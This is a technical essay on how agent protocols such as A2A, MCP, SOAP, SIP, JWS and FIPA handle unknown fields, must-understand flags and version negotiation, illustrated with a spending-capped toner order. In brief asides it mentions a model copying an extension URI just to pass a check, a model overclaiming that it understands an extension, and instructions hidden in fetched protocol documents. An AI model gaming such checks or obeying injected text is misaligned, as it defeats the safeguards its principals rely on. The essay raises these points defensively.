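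Flags do much better when harmless fields are common. With 50 timestamps for every cap, refusing everything gives a total loss of 51, compared with 1.50 for correct flags. Flags are still better if buyers remember to set them slightly more than half the time.

The figure of 100 also assumes that the price would have exceeded the cap. If that happened on only one order in 200, ignoring the cap would cost 0.50 on average, and refusing would cost more.

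### Flags in older protocols

An X.509 certificate is a signed file that ties a name, such as a website's, to a cryptographic key. Each extension in a certificate is marked critical or non-critical. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) requires software to reject a certificate if it contains a critical extension that the software does not recognise or whose information it cannot process. Software may ignore a non-critical extension that it does not recognise, but it must process one that it recognises.

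The people who define an X.509 extension largely decide whether issuers mark it critical or non-critical. One extension helps software find the right key, and issuers must mark it non-critical. Another limits what a key may do, such as checking signatures but not encrypting, and issuers should mark it critical. A third holds alternative names for the certificate's owner. Issuers must mark it critical if the main name field is empty, because software that skipped it would not know whose certificate it had.

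SOAP, a message format from the web standards body W3C, lets the sender put `mustUnderstand="true"` on any block in a message's header. A flagged block is presumed to change the meaning of something else in the message. A receiver must first find all the flagged blocks addressed to it. If there is any it does not understand, it returns an error and does no further processing.

This order of steps would matter to a selling agent, which might otherwise reserve stock or charge a card before it reached the spending cap, and then refuse an order it had already partly filled. Similarly, SIP, the protocol for setting up Internet calls, requires a server that rejects a request to make none of the changes the request would have caused.

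In SIP, the client uses a header field called `Require` to list the extensions that the server must understand. Rosenberg (2002), in *SIP*, gives the example of a call that requires an extension named `100rel`. A server that doesn't understand it must answer with error 420, "Bad Extension", and list `100rel` in a field called `Unsupported`. The server ignores ordinary header fields that it doesn't understand. Rosenberg points out that using `Require` adds no delay when both sides support the extension, because the call goes ahead. Negotiating first often adds an exchange of messages even then.

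SIP recommends that a client that receives error 420 retry without the extensions the server listed as unsupported. That is sensible for an optional improvement to a phone call, but it would be a mistake for a spending cap. A buying agent that followed this advice would lose 1 from the refusal and then 100 on the second attempt. A protocol would need to tell clients not to retry without an extension that restricts what the receiver may do.

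JSON Web Signature (JWS) is a format for signed data. Jones (2015), in *JSON Web Signature (JWS)*, defines a header field called `crit`, which lists the extensions that a recipient must understand. Adapted to the toner order, a header might contain:

```json
{"alg": "ES256", "crit": ["maxSpend"], "maxSpend": 200}
```

If the sender lists `maxSpend` in `crit`, a recipient that doesn't understand it must treat the whole signed object as invalid. If `maxSpend` isn't listed, that recipient must ignore it, under a rule quoted in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*. The signature must cover the `crit` list, so an intermediary can't remove a flag without invalidating the signature. SOAP's flag has no such protection unless the sender signs that part of the message separately.

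### How A2A extensions work

An A2A extension has a URI, which is a unique identifier such as `urn:example:signed-orders:v1`, and a specification of its own. Anyone can publish one. The A2A guide to extensions describes several kinds:

- Data-only extensions add information to the Agent Card, for instance about how the agent complies with European privacy law.
- Profile extensions add rules for ordinary messages, such as a fixed format for their contents.
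- Method extensions add new methods, like the `tasks/search` example above.
- State machine extensions add states, or steps between them, to the life of a task.

Extensions can't add fields to A2A's data structures or new values to its fixed lists, so they put their data in `metadata`, a part of the message that can hold anything. To report a "generating image" state, for example, an extension has to keep the official state "working" and add the detail in the metadata. This keeps older software from failing on an unfamiliar value, but it also means that nothing prompts older software to read the detail.

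An agent declares its extensions in its Agent Card. A seller that accepts only signed orders might include:

```json
"capabilities": {
  "extensions": [
    {"uri": "urn:example:signed-orders:v1",
     "description": "Every order must carry the buyer's signature",
     "required": true}
  ]
}
```

Extensions are off by default, so a client that doesn't recognize them gets the basic service. To turn some on, the client lists their URIs in the `A2A-Extensions` header of each request, and the agent should list the ones it activated in the same header of its response.

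Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, uses this mechanism for an optional feature. Its *a2a extension* lets a client ask for a newer version of the code that runs the agent's tasks. The card sets `required` to `false`, and the agent confirms the switch by listing the extension as activated in the response's metadata. If a client doesn't know the extension, the older code runs its task.

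If `required` is `true` for an extension and the client does not declare support for it in the request, version 1.0 of the A2A specification says the agent must return `ExtensionSupportRequiredError` (JSON-RPC code -32008, HTTP status 400). The guide uses "should" instead of "must", so a developer who read only the guide could conclude that enforcing a required extension is optional.

After a client declares support for an extension, the agent should also check that the client follows it. If a client activates the signed-orders extension and then sends an unsigned order, the agent should reject the order. This catches a client that copies the URI from the error message into its header just to get past the first check, as a language model trying to complete its task might well do. But it works only if the agent can see whether the client complied. The agent can see whether an order is signed,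 but not whether the client will delete a confidential price list after a day.

The A2A Project's *Extensions*, an earlier guide, gives signed messages as the intended use of `required`. It says agents should not mark data-only extensions as required because these extensions don't directly affect how clients form their requests. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes a data-only extension, built by the communications company Twilio, that publishes how quickly an agent responds. A client that ignores this extension might pick a slower agent. If the agent marked the extension as required, it would turn that client away over data similar to the timestamp in the cost example.

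A2A also does not allow an agent to substitute one version of an extension for another. A change that breaks compatibility needs a new URI, and an agent that supports only version 1 should ignore a request for version 2, or return an error if the extension is required. For example, if version 1 of a spending-limit extension applied the limit to each item and version 2 applied it to the whole order, falling back to version 1 would let an agent spend up to $2,000 on ten cartridges under a $200 limit.

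### A2A's flag runs from agent to client

An agent uses `required` to tell clients which extensions they must support. A seller can insist that buyers sign their orders, but a buyer can't use the flag to insist that a seller respect a spending limit. A2A messages have a field that lists the extensions they use, but the sender can't mark any as essential. A2A therefore lacks the must-understand flag that the buyer in the toner example needs.

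SIP's designers preferred to let clients, rather than servers, demand support for an extension. A SIP server that can't process a request without some extension may reply with error 421, "Extension Required", but Rosenberg recommends against this because it generally breaks interoperability. They probably preferred client demands because these can cause only the client's own request to fail, while a server's demand can shut out every client that hasn't implemented the extension.

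SIP also restricts flags to extensions that the IETF has put on its standards track, partly to stop servers from requiring a vendor's own features. A2A only offers advice on this point. Its guide warns that a required extension creates "a hard dependency for all clients" and recommends the flag only for extensions that are fundamental to an agent's core function and security. If several large sellers each required their own ordering extension, a buyer would have to implement all of them.

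A buying agent still has some ways to enforce its limit. The simplest is to read the Agent Card first and buy elsewhere if the card does not list the spending-limit extension. The specification recommends checking the card before using optional capabilities. But a listed extension may be unavailable to a particular buyer, because the agent offering it can restrict who may activate it.

The list of activated extensions may arrive too late to stop an order. If the buyer first asked for a quote with the extension turned on, the list would show whether the seller recognises it. But each request is separate, so the buyer would still have to trust the seller to activate the extension again for the order.

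Putting the requirement where an unprepared receiver can't skip it is more reliable. For example, a method extension could define `orders/placeWithLimit`. An agent without that method returns "method not found" and buys nothing. The buyer could instead send the order as structured data with its own media type, a label for the format of the contents. A2A has a `ContentTypeNotSupportedError` for formats that an agent can't handle. This seems less safe than a new method, because software that passes whatever it receives to a language model might let the model read the order and fill it anyway.

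The buyer could also write "spend no more than $200" in the text of the order. Nearly every seller that uses a language model would then see the limit, but the protocol would not require sellers to follow it.

### Senders that flag too much or too little

A sender that isn't sure whether a field matters has good reason to flag it. With the numbers above, if the receiver doesn't know the field, flagging it causes a loss of 1, while leaving it unflagged causes an expected loss of 100 times the probability that the field matters. Flagging is therefore better once that probability passes about 1%. If all senders did this, they would flag almost everything, and receivers would again refuse most of what they don't recognise.

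The older protocols discourage this. X.509 extensions are non-critical unless the issuer marks them otherwise, and Cooper warns that marking unusual extensions critical may stop certificates from working in general use. Cooper also lists eight extensions that all conforming software must recognise. Issuers can mark those critical with little risk, because no conforming receiver will reject a certificate on the grounds that they are unknown. An agent protocol could do the same for spending limits by including them in its core.

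Forgetting a flag is a worse mistake than setting one unnecessarily. In X.509, SOAP, SIP and JWS, the receiver may skip an element that has no flag, so if a developer forgets the flag, the failure is silent. Flags also protect only against dangers that somebody has foreseen.

A protocol could reverse the default by having senders mark the fields that are safe to skip and receivers refuse any other field they do not recognise. The loss from forgetting to mark a timestamp would rise from 0.01 to 1, but forgetting to mark a spending cap would do no damage, because a receiver that did not recognise the cap would refuse it. Chen and colleagues' rules for new BGP attributes start from a similar presumption. Under this default, though, developers would have to label every harmless addition, and some would probably label everything safe to avoid refusals.

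Who sets the flag also matters. The designer of a field can decide carefully, once, whether recipients must understand it, and every sender's software can then apply that decision without asking a language model to judge each message. But the designer can't know every sender's circumstances. For example, most buyers would accept a different carrier, but a buyer whose warehouse admits only one carrier would rather have no delivery. A reasonable compromise would let designers set a minimum requirement that senders could raise but not lower.

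### Receivers that miss the flag

A flag protects the sender only if the receiver checks it. Mondoo's *GHSA hm7r c7qw ghp6*, a copy of a security advisory, reports that fast-jwt, a library for signed login tokens, did not check `crit`. In the advisory's example, a token marks a policy requiring multi-factor login as critical. The library doesn't support the policy, so it should reject the token, but it accepts it. A service that relied on this library could let the user in without the second login step, and the issuer, which had marked the policy correctly, would have no sign of the failure.

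Receivers can also look for a flag in the wrong place. A2A's extension header used to be called `X-A2A-Extensions`. In December 2025 the developer wgd3 (2025) proposed updating A2A's Python code to the new name, while still reading the old one if the new one was missing. Without that fallback, an updated agent would treat an older client as if it had asked for no extensions. The client would get an error if one of them was required. Otherwise the agent would carry on without them, and the client would find out only if it checked the list of extensions in the response.

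Another risk is that an intermediary, such as a gateway of the kind Affinidi describes, can remove an extension in transit, so the receiver gets no sign that it was sent. But the same gateway can also reject any request that lacks a listed extension before the request reaches a policy or payment check. This lets the operator enforce a requirement even if the agent behind the gateway has no code for it.

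SOAP lets a sender address a flagged block to one role along the route, such as a cache manager. Receivers in other roles do not have to return an error for that block, even if it reached them through a routing mistake. A buyer that addressed its spending limit to a payment gateway would get no warning if the order bypassed the gateway and went straight to the seller.

A receiver may also understand only part of a flagged element. *Lack of clarity in X.509*, a June 2008 message to an X.509 mailing list, reported that browsers handled critical extensions differently. It asked what software should do if it recognised only some of the names in a critical list of alternative names. Cooper's profile for Internet certificates, published a month earlier, calls for rejecting any critical extension that contains information the software can't process. A2A's extension URIs don't resolve such cases.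 A seller might recognise the spending-limit extension but be unable to convert a limit in yen, and whether it should then refuse depends on the extension's specification.

Language models make it harder to say what counts as understanding. Under SOAP's strict definition, the receiver's software must have code that fully implements the meaning of the flagged block. A model that reads `spending-limit` and correctly infers its purpose does not meet that standard. Yet if the seller's software asked the model whether it understood the extension, the model would probably answer yes. The harness can check more safely by comparing the extension's URI with a list of extensions the developers have implemented.

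Adding a flag to an existing protocol is difficult because older receivers ignore fields they don't recognise, including the flag. JWS avoided this problem by requiring all implementations to process `crit` from the start. A2A recommends that implementations ignore unrecognised fields, so existing agents that follow this advice would skip a `mustUnderstand` field newly added to requests and fill the order. A2A's designers could add the field safely in a new protocol version, because an agent must return an error for a version it doesn't support.

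## The case for agreeing on versions and capabilities first

Ignoring, refusing and flagging are all ways to handle a spending limit after it has reached a seller that doesn't support it. Supporters of negotiation want the buyer to check for support first, while it can still change the order or choose another seller. Unknown elements should then be rare, and a receiver can treat the few that still arrive as errors.

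MCP is the best protocol to study here because it has used two designs. Through the revision of 25 November 2025, the client and server negotiated once, at the start of a connection. The revision of 28 July 2026 moved the negotiation into every request.

### The old handshake

Under Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025), a connection opens in three steps:

1. The client sends an `initialize` request with its capabilities and a protocol version, normally the latest it supports.
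2. The server replies with its own capabilities and a version. If it supports the client's version, it must repeat it. Otherwise it must name another version that it supports, normally its latest.
3. If the client supports the version in the reply, it sends an `initialized` notification and the work begins. If not, it should disconnect.

From then on, both sides must keep to the agreed version and use only the capabilities they negotiated. If the client did not list `elicitation`, for example, the server must not ask it to put a question to the user.

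The server offers only one version in reply, so the two sides can fail to agree on a version they share. Suppose the client supports `2025-11-25` and `2025-03-26`, and the server supports `2025-06-18` and `2025-03-26`. The client asks for its latest version, the server offers its own latest, and the client should disconnect, even though both support `2025-03-26`.

A server can also offer a version the client can't use. The database company pgEdge reports in *MCP Specification Compliance* that its MCP server originally answered `2024-11-05` whatever version the client requested. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, refused that answer because the 2024 revision predates the kind of HTTP connection Codex was using. The server now offers the newest handshake revision it supports that is no newer than the one requested.

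### Why MCP removed it

After a handshake, the server has to store the version and capabilities it agreed on with each client. A large service runs many copies of its server behind a load balancer, which sends each request to whichever copy is free. Only the copy that took part in the handshake has this information.

*Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025) explains that operators therefore had to tie each client to one instance, which spread the load unevenly. If that instance failed, the client had to connect to another and repeat the handshake. Developers also had to write code to store and eventually delete each client's session, a common source of bugs and memory leaks.

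Hefner and Roth decided against keeping the handshake as an option because every client and server would have needed two sets of logic. During the transition, many have two sets anyway, since old clients and servers are still in use.

### Negotiation inside each request

Under the new revision, a request to place an order might look like this:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 12, "method": "tools/call",
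 "params": {
   "name": "placeOrder",
   "arguments": {"item": "toner", "quantity": 10},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {"name": "buyer", "version": "3.1"},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {"elicitation": {}}
   }}}
```

The client must include its protocol version and capabilities in every request, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* recommends that it also identify its software. Over HTTP, the client also sends the version in a header, and the server must reject the request if the two versions differ.

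A server that doesn't support the version returns an error with a list of those it does support:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 12,
 "error": {
   "code": -32022,
   "message": "Unsupported protocol version",
   "data": {"supported": ["2025-11-25", "2025-06-18"],
            "requested": "2026-07-28"}
 }}
```

The client should pick a version from the list and retry, or tell the user that none is compatible. Because the client receives the whole list, it can't miss a shared version, which could happen under the handshake. The server also hasn't done any of the work, so there is nothing to undo.

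The retry can still drop a restriction. Suppose `maxTotal` became part of the core protocol in the newer version and the older one has no such field. The client would have to rewrite the order without its limit, and the seller would correctly fill it for $260. This is better than the seller silently ignoring the limit, because the buyer's own software removes it and could stop instead. But the specification tells clients to retry with any shared version, without requiring them to check what the older version leaves out. A careful client would check for lost restrictions before retrying.

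Under the Model Context Protocol, a client can call `server/discover` to learn a server's versions and capabilities in advance. The reply can also include plain-language instructions for the model. Every server must support this method, but clients don't have to use it. Calling it adds one exchange before the first order.

The Agentic AI Foundation summed up the design as "The request is the negotiation." Because each request repeats the version and capabilities, any instance can answer it, a benefit stressed in the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The instances need no shared storage, and when one fails, another can take the next request without a new handshake.

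In the example above, the repeated block is longer than the order, although a few hundred bytes rarely matter next to the cost of running a language model. But Hefner and Roth left out one item, the list of folders a client makes available, because it could be large. The server asks for it when needed.

If a client declares a capability in one request and omits it from the next, the server must treat it as absent for the second request. If the server needs that capability, it must return an error that names it. This rule prevents the server from relying on an agreement that no longer holds, but it covers only what the client declares.

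### When old and new software meet

The new revision broke compatibility with the old ones, so its specification explains what happens in each combination of old and new software. "Old" software uses the handshake, "new" software declares its version in each request, and some software supports both. The table condenses the matrix from Model Context Protocol and uses the specification's other rules to fill in the two combinations the matrix omits.

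| | Old server | New server | Server that supports both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old client | Works under the old rules | Fails with an error | Works, using the handshake |
| New client | Fails, possibly after the server has acted | Works | Works |
| Client that supports both | Works, after falling back to the handshake | Works | Works |

An old client fails on a new server because it opens with `initialize`, a method the server no longer has. The client can't switch to the new protocol by itself, so the server should name its supported versions in the error message, which may be the only explanation the user sees.

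The worst combination is a new client with an old server. The server may return an implementation-specific error, fail to respond, or process the request under the old rules. The last can happen when both protocols have a method with the same name, such as `tools/call`. The client declares the new version in `_meta` keys that the old server has no code for, so the declaration is itself an unknown element. If the server ignores those keys and doesn't require a handshake, it runs the tool.

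The client may not notice. Results under the new revision must contain a `resultType`, but clients must treat an older server's result that lacks one as complete, so the reply to the order can look like an ordinary success.

For many calls this does no harm, because the tool would have done the same thing under either revision, but the revisions handle cancellation differently. Over HTTP, a new client cancels a request by closing the response stream, while an old server requires a separate cancellation message. Suppose the seller reports the $260 price while processing the order, and the buying agent closes the stream to cancel. The buyer's software would record the order as cancelled, but the old server might still complete the purchase.

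A client can avoid this problem by calling `server/discover` first. An old server doesn't have that method, so it will probably return an error or not respond, without placing an order. The specification recommends this call for new clients that connect to a server on the same machine through its standard input and output (stdio). Under its rules for HTTP, clients that support both protocols try a new-style request and inspect any error before falling back to the old protocol. If that first request is an order and the old server fills it, there is no error to inspect. A client that makes purchases should probably call `server/discover` first over both stdio and HTTP.

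Clients also have to recognise the errors correctly. Under the specification, an error defined in the new revision means the server is new, and anything else means it is old. But the project renumbered the unsupported-version error from -32004 to -32022 before the final release. A client written for the draft and never updated wouldn't know the new code, so it could mistake a new server for an old one.

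### Choosing when to fall back

The official toolkits make different choices for developers. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*, the guide to the TypeScript toolkit, describes three settings for a client:

- `legacy`, the default, performs the old handshake without checking for anything newer.
- `auto` calls `server/discover` and falls back to the handshake if the server is old.
- A pin accepts one named revision and reports an error if the server does not offer it.

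By default, a TypeScript client keeps using the old protocol, even with servers that support the new one. The Ruby toolkit negotiates automatically by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol Versions*.

With automatic fallback, a client has to guess why a server hasn't replied. The TypeScript toolkit assumes that a server that doesn't reply is old if the connection uses stdio, but broken if it uses HTTP. Some old servers shut down when they receive anything before `initialize`, so on stdio the toolkit starts a second, temporary copy of the server to check whether it is old.

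A client can store the result to avoid checking every time. If a server recorded as new turns out to be old, the first request fails visibly. But when a server has upgraded since being recorded as old, everything continues to work over the old protocol, and nobody is told about the upgrade. The guide advises developers to date these records and discard them after a while.

Some developers reject automatic fallback. *MCP 2026-07-28 Support in AISIX AI Gateway* describes a gateway that uses only the revision its operator configured and fails if the server does not support it. The stated reason is that fallback would let a misconfigured system quietly depart from its settings, which somebody might discover weeks later in an audit. This applies the strict view's argument to versions. Automatic fallback seems fine for a tool that looks up the weather, but pinning the revision is safer for orders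 whose limit exists only in the newer one.

### Extensions in MCP

The MCP proposal *Extensions* (SEP-2133; Alexander, 2025) sets out how the two sides establish which optional extensions they both support. Each extension has an identifier made of a prefix and a name, such as `com.example/spending-limit`. The prefix should be a reversed domain name that the extension's author controls, so that two companies don't pick the same identifier by accident.

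Each side publishes a map from identifiers to settings. A seller's reply to `server/discover` might include:

```json
"capabilities": {
  "tools": {},
  "extensions": {
    "com.example/spending-limit": {"currencies": ["USD", "EUR"]},
    "com.example/gift-wrap": {}
  }
}
```

Each extension's specification defines its settings, and an empty object means the party supports the extension but has no settings to declare. Toolkits may support any extensions or none, but must leave them off until a developer turns them on.

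If only one side supports an extension, that side must either fall back to the core protocol or reject the request with an error. This rightly leaves the decision to the side that knows what the extension does. For example, a server that can supply an interactive screen should still send useful text to a client that can't display one. A server that depends on a login extension can reject clients that don't support it.

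The Model Context Protocol guide to extensions in the Python toolkit has an example closer to the toner order. A shop's server answers a call to `buy` with a receipt that the client must redeem for the goods. The server first checks that the client declared the receipts extension. If the client did not, the server returns error -32021 and sells nothing. Without this check, a client that lacked the extension would reject the reply because it did not recognise the `resultType`, but the server would already have issued the receipt, so the server's check is the main safeguard.

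If the extension is a spending limit, the buyer is the party that supports it. Falling back would mean ordering without a limit, just as a SIP client retries a request without the unsupported extension. The general rule allows this, so the extension's own specification would have to forbid it.

#### Changes to an extension

Alexander's proposal required a new identifier for any breaking change, one that would make existing software fail or misbehave. For example, if the spending limit changed from applying to each item to applying to the whole order, its identifier might become `com.example/spending-limit-v2`. Older software would not recognize the new identifier and would leave the extension off.

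MCP has since reversed this rule. Under Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, which follows a lifecycle proposal from September 2026, an extension normally keeps its identifier after a breaking change. For a stable extension, the core protocol revision that the two sides agree on also determines the extension's version. An experimental or beta extension should carry a revision label in its settings, and a party that receives an unknown label should not enable the extension.

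This is simpler for stable extensions, because one agreement settles both versions. It looks riskier for other extensions, because software written before an extension had a revision label may have no code to check for one. That software would recognise `com.example/spending-limit`, skip the unfamiliar setting, and apply the $200 limit to each cartridge. A new identifier protects even software whose developer never thought about revisions, so A2A's rule of a new URI for every breaking change seems better for extensions that restrict what an agent may do.

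#### What the extension rules leave open

Alexander pointed out that the proposal had no way for an extension to announce how it changes the message format, and no way to group extensions into a standard set. It also didn't define how an extension can depend on another extension or on a particular version of the core protocol. Stable extensions are now tied to core revisions, which resolves part of the dependency problem.

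Dependencies between extensions are the most troublesome gap. Suppose the spending limit relies on a separate extension for currency conversion. A seller could truthfully declare support for the spending limit but not the conversion, and the buyer's software would find a match. The seller's code would then determine whether a $200 limit applies to a price in yen.

Two independent extensions can also interact. If a seller supports both spending limits and discount codes, the parties may agree to use both and still differ on whether the limit applies before or after the discount. Ten optional extensions allow 1,024 combinations, far more than anyone will test. Alexander left these questions for later so that developers could start using a simple system, which was reasonable for a first version.

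### A2A's version header

In A2A, the client chooses a version before it sends anything. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the Agent Card lists the agent's addresses in order of preference, each with a protocol version and a connection type. The client takes the first entry it can use and sends the version in an `A2A-Version` header on every request. If it can't use any of them, it stops. An agent that receives a version it doesn't support returns `VersionNotSupportedError`.

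If a request has no `A2A-Version` header, the agent must assume version 0.3. This lets old clients keep working without changes, as long as the agent still supports 0.3. But the agent will also treat a 1.0 client as a 0.3 client if its developer forgot the header. An agent that supports only 1.0 will return an error, and the developer will find the mistake. An agent that supports both will try to read the message under the 0.3 rules. This will often fail too, because the two versions differ in many fields, but it would be worse if the agent accepted the message and interpreted it differently from what the client meant.

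MCP software has the same difficulty. In the Python toolkit, a server sends any request without a version header to its old-protocol code, according to Model Context Protocol's *Serving legacy clients*. pgEdge's server checks both the header and the message for a version, and handles the request under the new revision if either one indicates it. Its developers added the header check because a client that misspelt the version field would otherwise have been served under the old protocol without warning.

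### Negotiating the terms of a task

MCP and A2A mostly let the parties compare lists of features. Huang, Sheriff and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)*, propose that agents also agree on the terms of a particular job. Their protocol describes a capability by its purpose, inputs, outputs, operating limits and security requirements, and has ten steps:

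1. The requesting agent searches a directory for agents with the capability.
2. It ranks the candidates by fit, credentials, reputation, cost and risk.
3. It asks the best ones for a secure session.
4. They reply with their protocol versions, extensions and detailed capabilities.
5. The parties set up encrypted connections.
6. The requester accepts one candidate and rejects the others.
7. The chosen agent signs a commitment to the agreed terms.
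8. It does the work.
9. The requester accepts the result or aborts, with compensation if necessary.
10. The parties and the directory update their records.

In the paper's example, an agent needs a confidential contract translated into French within 24 hours. It considers four translation agents, drops one for weak security, and chooses a government-certified service that commits to accuracy, confidentiality and a deadline.

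The fourth and seventh steps are the useful ones for the toner order. The seller would describe in detail what it can do in the fourth step, then sign terms that include a maximum total of $200 in the seventh. If it charged $260, the buyer would have evidence of a broken promise, which a successful reply from MCP or A2A doesn't provide.

Before they sign, the agents check that their data formats match, that the provider has the resources and security it needs, and that the timing works. They also check that both sides understand the capability the same way. Huang and colleagues say the provider's interpretation should match the requester's expectations, but they give no procedure for checking this. This is the hard part, because two agents can sign the sentence "the limit is $200" and still disagree about whether the limit includes delivery charges.

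Huang and colleagues present a design and a reference implementation but report no measurements of how well it works. They acknowledge that it is complex, adds delay and computing overhead, and depends on a directory that could become a single point of failure. The ten steps may be worth it for a confidential contract, but they are a lot for a small order of toner cartridges, where a signed quote with a maximum total would give the buyer most of the benefit.

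### What an agreement cannot settle

Two programs that agree on a Model Context Protocol (MCP) version can still encounter unknown elements. An MCP version is the date of the last incompatible change, and compatible additions don't change it. Version `2026-07-28` can therefore gain an optional field that only one of the programs supports, so a seller could still ignore `maxTotal` after a correct negotiation.

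A client also can't tell from an agreed version whether a server supports everything in it. pgEdge's server accepts the March 2025 revision, which requires servers to handle batches of requests, but it can't read batches and returns an error. pgEdge documents this gap and notes that agreeing on a revision doesn't mean its server has all the optional features.

A supported feature can still contain unknown values, such as a spending limit in a currency the seller can't convert. Settings help if the extension's designer anticipated the problem, as with the list of currencies in the example above. But designers can't list every value that might matter, and agents use a lot of free text, which has no fixed set of values to list.

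Meanings are even harder to agree on. MCP defined a session and gave it an identifier, and clients and servers used sessions under agreed versions. More than a year later, clients still had no consistent idea of what a session was, according to *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions. If developers could disagree for that long about a concept in the core specification, they will surely disagree about some of the extensions that companies write for themselves.

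An agreement can also go out of date between the check and the order. The new MCP design makes this more likely in one respect, because any instance can answer any request. Suppose a seller is upgrading its instances one at a time, and an upgraded instance answers `server/discover` and lists the spending-limit extension. The order then goes to an instance that hasn't been upgraded. Both instances support the same core version, so there is no version error, and the second may ignore the limit. The old handshake would normally have kept both messages on one instance. A seller can avoid the problem by announcing an extension only after every instance supports it.

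Each agreement also covers only the two programs that made it, even when a gateway connects them to others. The AISIX gateway, for example, lets an old client use a new server by using a different protocol revision with each. The client's agreement with the gateway gives the client no information about the server. Likewise, a seller's promise to respect a limit does not bind a supplier to which the seller forwards the order.

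Finally, a declaration may be false, by mistake or on purpose. A buyer can easily test some declarations, for example by asking the seller for a quote on ten cartridges with a limit of $1. If the seller quotes $260 without mentioning the limit, it isn't applying the limit. If it declines, that is weaker evidence that it would apply the limit to an order, because the code that places orders may differ from the code that prepares quotes.

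## The case for letting AI agents interpret and ask

With version numbers, must-understand flags and capability lists, a receiver only checks whether an element's label matches something in its code. A seller's agent that uses a language model can also read the name `spending-limit`, look up a description, or ask the buyer what the limit covers. Supporters of a fifth view want protocols to rely on this ability, so that a receiver can act correctly on elements nobody has written code for.

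### FIPA's "not-understood" message

Agents could report that they hadn't understood a message long before language models existed. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, published a language for messages between software agents. Each message has a type, such as `request` or `inform`. FIPA (2002) defined the type `not-understood`, with which an agent reports that it did not understand something another agent just did, usually sending a message.

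A `not-understood` reply contains the original message and a reason. It also means that nothing has happened as a result of that message. An agent might send it because it has no code for a certain type of message, or because it was expecting a different message at that point in the exchange. Here is one of FIPA's examples, simplified and adapted to the toner order:

```text
(query-if
  :sender buyer   :receiver seller
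  :ontology office-supplies
  :content "((in-stock toner))")

(not-understood
  :sender seller   :receiver buyer
  :content "((the query above)
             (unknown (ontology office-supplies)))")
```

An ontology is a shared vocabulary that defines each term. The seller doesn't have the `office-supplies` ontology, so it can't tell what `in-stock` means. The reply shows the buyer what was missing.

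FIPA kept this reply separate from `refuse` and `failure`:

| Reply | What the buyer may conclude | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `not-understood` | Nothing has happened, because the seller could not interpret the message | The seller does not have the buyer's vocabulary |
| `refuse` | The seller has not done what the buyer asked, because it cannot | The buyer's account has too little money |
| `failure` | The seller thought the action was possible and tried it, but did not complete it | The stock database stopped responding |

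The buyer's best next step depends on what went wrong. If the seller did not understand a message, the buyer can rephrase it, but rephrasing won't help if the account doesn't have enough money. After a failure, it may be worth trying again later.

A preliminary version of the standard, FIPA (2000), required every agent to implement `not-understood` but left almost all the other message types optional. An agent may send it at any point in an exchange. Under the interaction rules in FIPA (2002), this message may end the exchange and cancel any commitments the two sides have made. If a seller agreed to a price and then received a delivery note it couldn't interpret, replying with `not-understood` might therefore cancel the agreed price too.

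FIPA also warned that the other agent might not understand the reason. Agents need a shared vocabulary for explanations too, and the software of the time couldn't learn a new one from a few sentences of English. A developer usually had to add it.

### Why shared vocabularies were hard to maintain

An earlier agent language, KQML, also had a field for naming the ontology, along with the replies `sorry` and `error`. Labrou and Finin, in *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*, reported that systems using the same agent language often couldn't work together, and blamed this largely on small differences in practical conventions that the standards didn't cover. The standards defined the message types in terms of beliefs and intentions, using logic that was often impossible to run efficiently. Programmers who didn't implement the logic probably followed their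 own understanding of what each type meant.

The vocabularies took a lot of work to build and maintain. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026) traces the attempts, including the Semantic Web, a project to label the web's data with machine-readable meanings. Many organisations had to agree on the terms, then somebody had to label the data and keep the labels up to date, with no business model to pay for the work. In an experiment called Agentcities, even agents that complied with the standards needed separate agreements before they could work together. Narrower vocabularies did better. By 2016, more than 31% of web pages used labels from Schema.org, which covers common things such as products and events.

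Petrova and colleagues argue that language models have moved meaning from the data into the model. A model has learned what "in stock" means from ordinary text, so a buyer and seller don't need to agree on an ontology first. But without one, they have no written definition to settle a disagreement.

### Agora: writing the format down

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) proposes Agora, a protocol that is meant to restore the written definition. Agents use ordinary language for rare requests and negotiate a fixed format for frequent ones. They record the format in a protocol document, a plain-text description that contains everything an agent needs to use the format. The document's identifier is its hash, a short code computed from the text. The hash changes automatically whenever the text does, so two agents that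 use the same hash are using the same wording. A2A instead relies on developers to choose a new URI after a breaking change.

A buyer that wanted to order toner over Agora would go through these steps:

1. The buyer sends the hash, at least one address from which the seller can download the document, and the order. (If the order is in ordinary language, the hash is empty.)
2. If the seller doesn't have the document, it downloads a copy and checks the hash.
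3. If the seller can't use the protocol, it replies with the status `rejected`.
4. Otherwise, the seller processes the order with code it already has for this protocol, or its model reads the document and works out what to do.

An unfamiliar format therefore arrives with a pointer to its own description. A seller that had never handled a spending limit could read that the limit covers the whole order, see that a $260 order exceeds a $200 limit, and decline. It needs no special code, because the model can easily compare the two numbers once it knows what they mean. A description is not enough for every extension, however. A seller that reads about signed orders still needs software that can check a signature. Reading descriptions also creates a security problem, because text from a stranger may contain instructions aimed at the model.

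If the protocol document covers an error, the seller reports it with the status `success` and puts the error message in the body. A buyer whose software checks only the status would therefore record a declined order as a purchase.

#### An agreed weather format

Marro and colleagues demonstrate the negotiation with two agents. One manages bookings for guided tours of London, and the other provides weather forecasts. At first, the tour agent's language model writes each question in English, and the weather agent's model writes a sentence in reply. The agents then agree that the tour agent will send a date and a location in JSON, and that the weather agent will return the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres, and one of four conditions (sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy). Each agent writes code for its own side, so later forecasts don't need a language model.

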